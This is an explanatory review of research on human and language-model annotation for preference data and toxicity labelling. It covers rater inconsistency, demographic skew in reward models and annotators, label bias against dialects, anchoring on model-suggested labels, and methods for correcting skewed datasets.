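The examples come from PRISM, the dataset of people's conversations with 21 chatbots described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical prompt and answer two ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes can't be generalized to all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' own reading of each case.

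It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The paper reports a rate of 19.9% for similar pairs in PRISM in its main results, but about 55% in an appendix for what appears to be the same similarity threshold. PRISM's participants also often rated several answers side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other answers shown with it. If a developer uses the scores only to record which answer scored highest, shifting them all by the same amount does no harm.

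### Inconsistent wording and label skew

The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

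The averages show which of these inconsistencies would mislead a model. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The individual swings mostly cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording pushed many people in the same direction. That is label skew. (The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, so some people may have seen a real difference.)

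Random answers damage a reward model less than systematically biased ones, though they weaken what it learns. Suppose 80% of people with a real preference choose answer A over answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If 30% of all annotators have no opinion and choose at random, A wins 71% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.90, but A still gets the higher score. If people without an opinion tend to choose the longer answer instead, they add a preference for length that nobody actually holds.

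Consistency checks don't detect when annotators interpret a label differently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences, which could also affect the group differences in emotional awareness that Ali and colleagues found. Ali and colleagues' participants rated each answer only once, so the data can't show how much of the low agreement within groups came from unstable judgments.

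### Removing inconsistent annotators

To study the effect on majority votes, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and then compared two variances:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. In the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

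That figure is hard to reproduce from the details given. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts (about 11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. Those add up to 28, or 18.7% of prompts, which may be where the published figure comes from. Removing half of the annotators at random would probably change some close votes too, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

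Another problem is that the ratio doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one person gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 30 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, although that person might rate the same prompt identically every time and is arguably reading the prompts more carefully. People who rate everything in a dangerous theme as harmful will tend to have low ratios, so the link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly a product of the measure.

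Removing people with high ratios could discard careful annotators along with careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, so developers could not avoid the problem by recruiting different groups. Developers could check each person's consistency directly by repeating 5 to 8% of their items, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate would add 5 to 10% to the cost of labelling.

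### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Instead of training on known groups, researchers can take existing reward models and ask whose opinions they match. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models and a set of American opinion surveys. Yang had each model score every possible answer to a survey question and converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For questions whose answers form a scale, the match with a group is:

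match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average distance the model's percentages would have to move along the scale to equal the group's. A perfect match scores 1.

The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views less well. The models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67, but the correlation for education was only 0.42, so the education result is less consistent.

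The method may favour groups whose members disagree. Suppose a reward model can't tell four answers apart and gives each 25%. Its match with a group that splits evenly is 1, while its match with a group that splits 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% is 0.7. Such a model would appear to represent divided groups better than groups with firm shared views. This would fit the poor match with people at the political extremes, and several such models would rank the groups alike. Yang's results don't rule out this explanation.

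A good overall match can also hide errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that assigns 20% to the first group and 80% to the second reverses the groups' preferences but matches the population's 50–50 split exactly.

Yang also tried prompting the reward models to represent a particular group, for example by adding a description of a person's sex or education. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. Yang does not trace the models' leanings to the people who labelled their data, and some models may have had few human labellers. Starling, one of the seven models, learned from rankings by GPT-4. Most of Yang's measurements date from 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

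### When both answers express the same values

Recruiting varied annotators achieves little if the answers they compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If every answer to a moral question favours individual choice, an annotator who values tradition cannot express that preference. The study also found that prompting models to write deliberately different answers greatly improved how well training captured people's varied preferences.

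Another approach is to build differences between groups into the data from the start. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) describes preference data derived from a survey covering 20 countries. Training on one country's data moved models closer to that country's values. This supports the claim that models can learn a population's preferences, though data built from survey answers about values should contain a much clearer signal than ordinary ratings of chatbot answers.

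### What developers disclose about annotators

Some research datasets include detailed information about their annotators. PRISM records nine traits for each participant, including age, education, religion and English proficiency. Developers of commercial chatbots, however, normally keep even their instructions to annotators private.

Even public preference data often lacks the information outsiders need to repeat the tests above. To compare groups as Ali and colleagues did, a researcher must know who gave each rating. Checking stability requires repeated ratings of the same answer by the same person, which Ghafouri and colleagues note are rare in the most widely used datasets.

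Publishing a full profile of every annotator would risk revealing who they are, because a few traits can be enough to identify someone in a small pool. A summary like OpenAI's 2022 survey avoids most of that risk. It shows who made up the pool, but not whether particular groups preferred different answers or whose choices the developer filtered out.

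## Language models as annotators

A language model can label text on its own, while a program sends it comments one at a time and records its answers. It can also suggest labels for people to accept or correct. To collect preference data, developers give a model two chatbot answers and written principles, such as preferring the more honest answer, and record which answer it picks. They then train a reward model or a chatbot on those choices, as they would on people's choices.

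Written principles don't determine how a model applies them. In the work by Gaebler and colleagues described earlier, the principles discouraged sycophancy, but weights fitted to one model's rankings rewarded it. Models that judge answers also tend to overvalue style, as reward models do.

### Why one model's errors don't cancel

If a single model labels a whole dataset and reads friendly insults as attacks, it will repeat that mistake throughout the data. In a crowd, people who make the same mistake label only some of the comments, and others may outvote them. Reiter and colleagues found that models mostly repeat their own labels, so asking the model to label a comment again rarely helps.

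Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for how much extra labels help. It applies when annotators estimate a number, such as the share of women who would call a comment toxic, and researchers average k estimates:

mean squared error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here b is the annotators' average error, V is the variance of single estimates around that average, and γ is the correlation between two annotators' deviations from it. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

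Suppose people's estimates are 5 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.02. Suppose also that a model's estimates are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points and no correlation. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Estimates averaged | People | One model, asked repeatedly |
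|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 10 points |

The model beats one person easily and ten people narrowly, but it is no better after a hundred answers than after one.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to push models in this direction. Amin and colleagues compared the same models before and after that training. For Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the variance fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level, while the average error in estimating women's views rose from 1 percentage point to 10. Ministral 3, another model family, changed similarly. These errors are averages over many comments, so mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the earlier versions may have been less accurate on single comments than the 1-point figure suggests.

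Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Averaging estimates from different model families reduced the error modestly, but the average was often still worse than the best single model's estimate. Making one model's answers more random helped little.

### Avoiding harmful labels and overusing them

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, June 2026) tested language models for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. Three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters) labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each task had 280 to 860 tweets with existing human labels. The table shows the models' errors with a plain prompt on the two tasks that have a harmful label.

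| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

The direction of the error depends on the task as well as the model. Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient and the other two as overcorrecting, which fits the hate speech results, but on offensive language all three models missed harmful tweets more often than they flagged harmless ones.

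Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, because its missed tweets and false alarms happened to be equal in number. About a third of the tweets it labelled hateful were harmless according to the human labels. A researcher who compared only the totals would have missed these errors.

People labelled 67.5% of the tweets about abortion as "against", while Mistral and Qwen2.5 each gave that label to 43.9% and Zephyr to 27.9%. All three models overused the neutral label "none" instead. Kotte calls this neutrality bias, but it could also result from the models failing to detect implied opinions, and the audit did not examine individual tweets to separate the two causes. It also covered only one political topic.

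Kotte tried three other prompts: one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a mere labelling function, and one that let it reason before answering. None fixed the problem across models. With Mistral, the share of tweets labelled "against" was 37.1% under the safety prompt and 53.9% with reasoning, so the choice of prompt could substantially change the public opinion a researcher reports. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, cite a replication of 37 labelling tasks from published social science in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant.

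Preference training may explain why some models overuse harmful labels, but the evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhang, which found that models trained only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, used abusive labels too rarely, while models that had also been through preference training, such as GPT-3.5, used them too often. Zephyr doesn't fit this pattern, because it had heavy preference training and still missed most of the offensive tweets. The three models in the audit also differ in their original data and design, so Kotte does not claim to have found the cause.

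Kotte recommends comparing a model's labels with 50 to 100 human ones before using it on a full dataset. A sample that size would expose Mistral's 60% false positive rate, but it would measure smaller error rates imprecisely. If 43 of 100 tweets are hateful and the model misses 32% of those, the margin of error on that miss rate is about 14 percentage points.

### Hate speech in Bangla

Using models as annotators is especially attractive for languages with few labelled datasets, but the models have seen less text in those languages. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube on gender, religion, entertainment, politics and geopolitics. People sorted them into categories such as harassment, violence, propaganda and not hateful, and seventeen models then labelled the same comments.

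The models did poorly, and larger ones were not reliably better. For example, GPT-4o Mini had an F1 score of 42.4% when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. Small differences in the instructions also changed the labels.

To test for bias, the researchers changed only the annotator's identity in the prompt, for example from male to female, and counted a model as biased if its label changed. This makes sense for prescriptive labels. But if the labels are meant to record opinions, men and women may disagree about a comment, and a model that gives both the same label could be less accurate than one that changes its label. Deciding which changes are errors would require separate labels from Bangla-speaking men and women.

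### Classifiers trained on model labels

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, tested whether labels from language models can replace human ones in training a model to detect news sentences with biased wording. Three open models labelled each sentence, and the majority label was used. The prompts included up to eight similar sentences that people had labelled, with explanations by GPT-4, so the labels still depended partly on human input. The researchers then kept equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences from each part of the political spectrum, 48,330 in total.

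They trained one copy of RoBERTa on these labels and another on BABE, a dataset labelled by experts. On two expert-labelled test sets, the classifier trained on model labels came close to or beat the one trained on BABE. It also did 5 to 9% better than the three models that had supplied its labels. A classifier can outperform the models that labelled its data because random mistakes give it no pattern to learn, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. It would still learn any leaning that at least two of the three models shared.

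The classifier trained on model labels found more of the biased sentences than the other classifier did, but it also flagged more neutral ones. It was also less robust when the researchers altered sentences to test for reliance on superficial clues. Classifiers with similar overall scores can therefore differ in ways that matter to users, such as how often they mark neutral reporting as biased.

The classifiers also learned from very different amounts of data, about 34,000 model-labelled sentences compared with about 3,100 sentences from BABE. The experiment supports the claim that many cheap labels can match a small number of expensive ones, but it doesn't show that one label from a model is as good as one from an expert. Horych and colleagues had also found in a preliminary test that GPT-4 Turbo was clearly more accurate than the three models they used, but they left it out because of its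 cost.

### When models estimate a group's view better than people

The strongest case for models as annotators comes from Amin and colleagues, who asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic, rather than whether it was toxic. About 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had rated each of the 120 comments, and the study used each group's average as the correct answer. The models and other people then estimated these percentages without seeing the ratings.

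Amin and colleagues split an annotator's average error b into two parts. One comes from misrepresenting the group, for example by thinking only of the members one knows. The other comes from misjudging how the group would see a particular comment, perhaps by assuming it shares one's own standards. Squaring the total gives:

b² = (group error)² + (judgment error)² + 2 × group error × judgment error

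If a man's social circle and his personal standards each make his estimate of women's views 10 points too low, his total error is 20 points. His squared error is then 400, twice the 200 he would get by squaring the two errors separately and adding them. The researchers argue that people's errors often add up this way, because someone's social circle and personal standards tend to go together. In a model, the two errors come from different stages of training, so they may partly cancel.

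A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups, even when the person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic. They made larger errors about groups other than their own, especially when women estimated men's views. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

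That last comparison is a weak test, because the share among a handful of people is a poor estimate of a group's view, as the example of quotas showed. A model can match that estimate's accuracy and still be far off. But many datasets have only three to five labels per comment, so the result matters for anyone using them to estimate a group's average view.

Models did worse on less common groups and usually on more specific ones. In a dataset of safety ratings, errors grew as the question narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But for several models, the error fell when the question narrowed from Generation Z to men of that generation with at most a high school education.

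A model can also estimate a group's average rating well without capturing how the group differs from others. To test this, the researchers checked how well annotators' estimates tracked the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment. For the difference between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated their own group's views, but below 0.1 for several models, including GPT-5.1 at high reasoning. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people only with less reasoning. For the difference between women and men, the best models did not differ significantly from people.

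Reasoning before answering sometimes worsened models' estimates of how many raters would find a comment toxic. One comment declared that men are trash, and 89% of non-binary raters found it toxic. Alibaba's Qwen3 model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated 42%. It had considered whom the comment attacked instead of how the raters would react. Reasoning also tended to lower the estimates of models whose estimates were otherwise too high, which reduced their error.

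### Answering as a member of a group

Researchers can also give a model a demographic profile and ask it to rate a text as that person would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models this way in September 2026. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, and the researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real annotators. They scored the match with the same kind of measure that Yang used for reward models, where 1 means the spreads are identical.

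Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best, and men and women about equally. They therefore did not label like an average annotator.

Adding a profile made chat models worse at representing some groups. For offensiveness, describing the annotator as Black reduced the match with Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, putting the model's answers about 0.3 points further from theirs on the five-point scale. The profile of a Black woman reduced it by 0.087. Profiles of white people and men tended to improve the match across the three tasks. Almost every profile tended to improve it in versions of the models from before instruction training, which suggests that this training caused the uneven effect.

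The profiles seem to trigger exaggerated expectations about groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but the matching profile raised the chat models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but their profile raised the models' ratings.

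Each text has only about six human ratings across all groups, so a group's ratings of one text may come from just one or two people. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated their comparisons with measures less sensitive to this problem. An earlier study of sexism labels, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, also found that profiles often failed to improve GPT-4o and Llama 3 models and sometimes made them less accurate.

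These results are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues, who asked models for a percentage instead of having them play a person. They cite a 2025 study that found models better at describing a group's opinions than at imitating its members. Estimating an average is also easier than reproducing how people's answers vary.

### People who check suggested labels

Some working systems have people check a model's labels as a safeguard, but seeing a suggested label can change what the checker thinks. In *Media Bias Detector (2025)*, a tool that tracks news coverage, people validate the model's labels instead of labelling articles independently.

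Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) measured how a language model's suggestions affect human annotators' labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either listed below the text or already highlighted.

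Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels it gave. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Highlighting the labels in advance raised the share on which all five workers agreed with GPT-4 from 8% to 38%. An agreement score would make that dataset look more reliable, although much of the agreement came from workers seeing the same suggestions.

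Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed workers' labels, which affected both the model's measured quality and the apparent content of the conversations. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

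It is less clear that the workers became less accurate. Choosing among 20 labels is difficult, and good suggestions could have reminded people of labels they had missed. There was no independent correct answer to check their choices against. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either did with the unassisted workers, which could mean that both models were right or that they made the same errors. Either way, a model's accuracy should not be measured using labels that the model itself suggested.

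Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident in their answers but did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

Experts are also influenced by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. But *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students changed many wrong suggestions, often where the model had treated an unrelated tweet as a comment on the pandemic measures. Such errors are probably easier to spot than a plausible but doubtful reading of someone's motives. The researchers also warn that people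 may accept more errors as they come to trust a model that is usually right.

### How recent the tested models are

Several of these studies appeared in 2026 but used much older models.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Horych and colleagues | Zephyr, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 as annotators |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4 (a 2023 version) and Llama 3.1 |
| Kotte | Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all small |
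| Hasan and colleagues | 17 models, up to OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Open models up to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 |
| Amin and colleagues | Several families, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 |

Kotte's error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, and Kotte does not claim that they apply to larger systems. The poor scores on Bangla may also be out of date. The evidence on estimating group views is more recent, but even GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model. Törnberg included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the dialect bias test described earlier and still found skewed labels, so greater ability had not removed the problem by then.

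How suggestions affect people depends less on the model's age. A more accurate model will make fewer wrong suggestions, but people may find the remaining errors harder to notice. Testing this would require repeating the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues with a current model and planting known errors among its suggestions.

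## Corrections after the labels are collected

Collecting new labels is expensive, so researchers have tried to repair skewed datasets, or the models trained on them, instead. They remove or reweight examples, change the training method, or alter suspect labels automatically. The results are hard to judge because the test labels usually have the same skew as the training labels. If a corrected classifier rightly labels 100 tweets as harmless that annotators had labelled offensive, they count as 100 new errors in the test. A small drop in measured accuracy may therefore mean that the correction worked or that it made the classifier worse.

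### Removing examples that give away the label

Liu and colleagues, who sorted inference pairs into easy and hard ones by their telltale phrases, also tried removing pairs with such phrases from the SNLI training data. They chose a cutoff, such as 70%, and removed every pair containing a phrase that predicted one label more often than that. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random. The table shows the accuracy of InferSent, the 2017 network, in percent.

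| Pairs removed | Data left | All test pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Phrases above 80% | 67.4% | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| Phrases above 70% | 43.8% | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| Random pairs | 43.8% | 82.8 | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| Phrases above 50% | 4.0% | 66.9 | 64.6 | 56.0 |

With the 70% cutoff, the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 38 points to 25, but about 11 of those 13 points came from lower accuracy on the easy pairs. The method helped somewhat with the hard pairs, where it beat random removal by 5.5 points. The strictest cutoff left too little data, and the network did worse on the hard pairs than with no correction.

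### Giving less weight to predictable examples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset* *Generalization Ability*, kept all the pairs but made the predictable ones count for less:

1. They divided the training pairs into ten parts, trained BERT on the hypotheses in nine of them, and had it predict the labels in the tenth. They rotated the parts until every pair had a prediction.
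2. They gave each pair a weight of 1/P, where P is the probability that BERT assigned to the pair's actual label without the premise.
3. They rescaled the weights so that the three labels had equal totals, then trained the full model on pairs drawn in proportion to their weights.

Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "nobody", and 950 of them are contradictions, 30 are neutral and 20 are entailments. If BERT's estimates match these shares, a contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and an entailment gets 1/0.02, or 50. Each label then has a total weight of 1,000, so "nobody" no longer predicts the label.

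The drawback is that 20 entailments now count for as much as 950 contradictions. A mistake in one of them matters a great deal, and so does an error in P. If BERT had estimated 0.002 instead of 0.02, the weight would have been 500. Zhang and colleagues therefore smoothed the weights:

weight = 1 / ((1 − ε)P + ε)

With ε at 0.01, no weight can exceed 100, and an entailment in the example gets 34.

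With this setting, a network given only the hypotheses from SNLI did little better than guessing. The full model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on hard pairs but fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on easy pairs. On MultiNLI, with ε at 0.02, accuracy fell on both easy and hard pairs, from 66.2% to 62.2% on the hard ones.

The better evidence for the method comes from two other datasets, SICK and JOCI, in which people had only labelled ready-made pairs. Three of the four gains there were below one point, small enough to be chance variation in training, but the model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI. MultiNLI's clues tend to point to the wrong label in JOCI, so a model gains more there by relying on them less.

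Neither removing nor down-weighting examples corrects for clues that involve both sentences, such as "camera" in a premise and "crying" in its hypothesis. A model given only the hypothesis can't detect these clues, so the pairs containing them would keep their full weight.

### Penalising traces of dialect

For toxicity data, the feature that researchers want a classifier to ignore is often known in advance. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tried to remove information about AAE from a classifier's internal representation of a tweet. The system has an encoder, which turns the tweet into a list of numbers, and two predictors that use those numbers. One predicts toxicity, and the other, called the adversary, predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. Training works as follows:

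1. Train the encoder and the toxicity predictor in the normal way.
2. Train the adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's numbers.
3. Retrain the encoder and the toxicity predictor to reduce the penalty below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the adversary can look for any traces of dialect that remain.

penalty = α × toxicity error + (1 − α) × distance of the adversary's answer from 50%

An adversary that always outputs 50% cannot tell the dialects apart. The researchers set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. Values near zero ruined the toxicity predictions, and large values led to overfitting.

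The results depended on the dataset. With the Founta data, the false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets that the researchers treated as harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. With the Davidson data, the false positive rate for "offensive" on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%.

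The researchers attribute the failure to the test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, so only 49 could produce a false positive, and a rise of four points amounts to about two tweets. But this doesn't explain why the classifier also failed to improve on the sample of 20,000, where its rate rose from 23.7% to 24.3%. A likelier reason is that the training data contained almost no harmless AAE, which hiding the dialect can't make up for.

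Even with the Founta data, the encoder kept much of the information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about ten points on either dataset, and further training sharply reduced accuracy on toxicity. Some words are signs of both AAE and abuse in these datasets, so removing information about dialect also removes some of the information about abuse.

### Filtering and relabelling compared

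Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several corrections in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. They combined the "abusive" and "hateful" labels into a single "toxic" label and trained the same model, RoBERTa, each time.

Two of the methods, AFLite and DataMaps, keep only a third of the training data. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the tweets that most of them label correctly, and repeats this until the dataset reaches that size. DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in each tweet's recorded label during training. It can then select the tweets with consistently high confidence (easy), consistently low confidence (hard) or changing confidence (ambiguous).

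A third method, debiased training, keeps all the data. Researchers train the main model together with a limited one that receives only the suspect feature, such as the estimated dialect. The limited model accounts for whatever that feature can predict, which encourages the main model to learn from other features. The researchers discard the limited model after training.

The last method is relabelling. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet in AAE should get the same label as its equivalent in white-aligned English:

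1. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets labelled "toxic".
2. A classifier judged each translation.
3. If it judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless.

This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. For example, GPT-3 turned "yo ass" into "you" in a complaint about people who text badly, and the tweet's label changed to harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the new labels would be wrong.

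The table gives each model's false positive rate on AAE tweets in the Founta test set. It also shows how often each model flagged tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, uncorrected | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
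| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Filtering reduced bias in the data more than in the models trained on it. In the hard third, the correlation between AAE and the toxic label was 0.29, down from 0.41 in the full dataset. A model trained on the hard third had fewer false positives on AAE tweets, but it still flagged African American authors 1.8 times as often as white ones, slightly more than the uncorrected model's 1.7.

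Debiased training reduced the bias linked to swear words more than the bias linked to dialect. The uncorrected model flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained a swear word. Debiased training with a limited model that had access only to those words lowered the figure to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Swear words often accompany abuse in this dataset, so a model that gives them less weight also loses useful information.

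Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than removing bias automatically, and that future work should concentrate on label quality. Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap between African American and white authors. But its false positive rate was only one percentage point lower than that from training on the hardest third of the data, and most of the gap between authors remained. The comparison of authors used 12,000 tweets, probably only a thousand or so of them by African Americans, so small differences between methods there are weak evidence.

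The relabelling was also crude. The classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the original labels, so they reproduced any bias in them that was unrelated to dialect. "Oh fucking hell take a day off man" kept its toxic label because its translation still contained a swear word. GPT-3 could also have removed a real insult along with the dialect. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, warn against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label AAE tweets. Researchers could also tell new annotators each tweet's dialect, which led people to label AAE more leniently in the experiment described earlier.

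### Weighting annotators to match a population

When the labels are opinions, they may all be honest and still come from the wrong mix of people. Survey researchers correct for this by giving more weight to groups that are under-represented in their sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same method to annotators. Each annotator in a group gets the weight:

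weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Suppose half of a website's users are British editors and half are American newcomers, and that 20% of the editors and 60% of the newcomers would call the muppet comment an attack. The share for all users is 40%. Only five of the site's 20 annotators are British.

| Group | Share of users | Share of annotators | Weight | "Attack" labels | Weighted labels |
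|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British editors | 50% | 25% | 2 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| American newcomers | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 10 |

Without weights, 10 of the 20 labels are "attack", or 50%. With weights, the figure is 8 of 20, or 40%, which is correct.

Weighting can't add a view that nobody in the sample holds. If all five British annotators had said "not an attack", which would happen by chance about a third of the time, the weighted share of "attack" labels would be 30%. Raising the British annotators' weight further would lower that share, because none of them chose "attack". If the site had no British annotators, the formula would divide by zero.

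Weighting also makes the result depend more on a few people. In the example, a British annotator's misclick counts three times as much as an American's, and the 20 weighted labels are about as informative as 15 equally weighted ones.

PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, applies the weights by copying labels. Eckman and colleagues tested it on simulated annotators. For each of the 3,000 tweets from the experiment on screen design, they calculated the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. They then simulated two equally common types of person. The lenient type was less likely than this share to call the tweet offensive and the strict type more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. One skewed dataset had six labels per tweet from the lenient type and three from the strict type. The weights were 0.75 and 1.5, which the researchers rescaled to 1 and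 2, so they added one copy of every label from the strict type.

They trained RoBERTa on each version and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the real share of "offensive" labels. On the skewed data, this error grew as the difference between the two types of annotator increased. With PAIR, it stayed close to the error of a model trained on a balanced set of annotators. F1 scores hardly differed between the datasets. Even when the two types differed most from the real share, having twice as many lenient annotators lowered a typical tweet's share of "offensive" labels by only 10 points, which left most tweets on the same side of a 50% cutoff.

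PAIR didn't help with hate speech, probably because the label was rare. It showed signs of working on ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of the real annotators had called hate speech. The researchers simulated each dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The simulation also avoided the hardest practical problem, because group membership was the only reason annotators differed. Like a recruitment quota, weighting reduces a skew only if it covers traits that affect the labels. Researchers also need annotators to report those traits truthfully, and they need reliable population figures, which may be hard to find for politics or attitudes.

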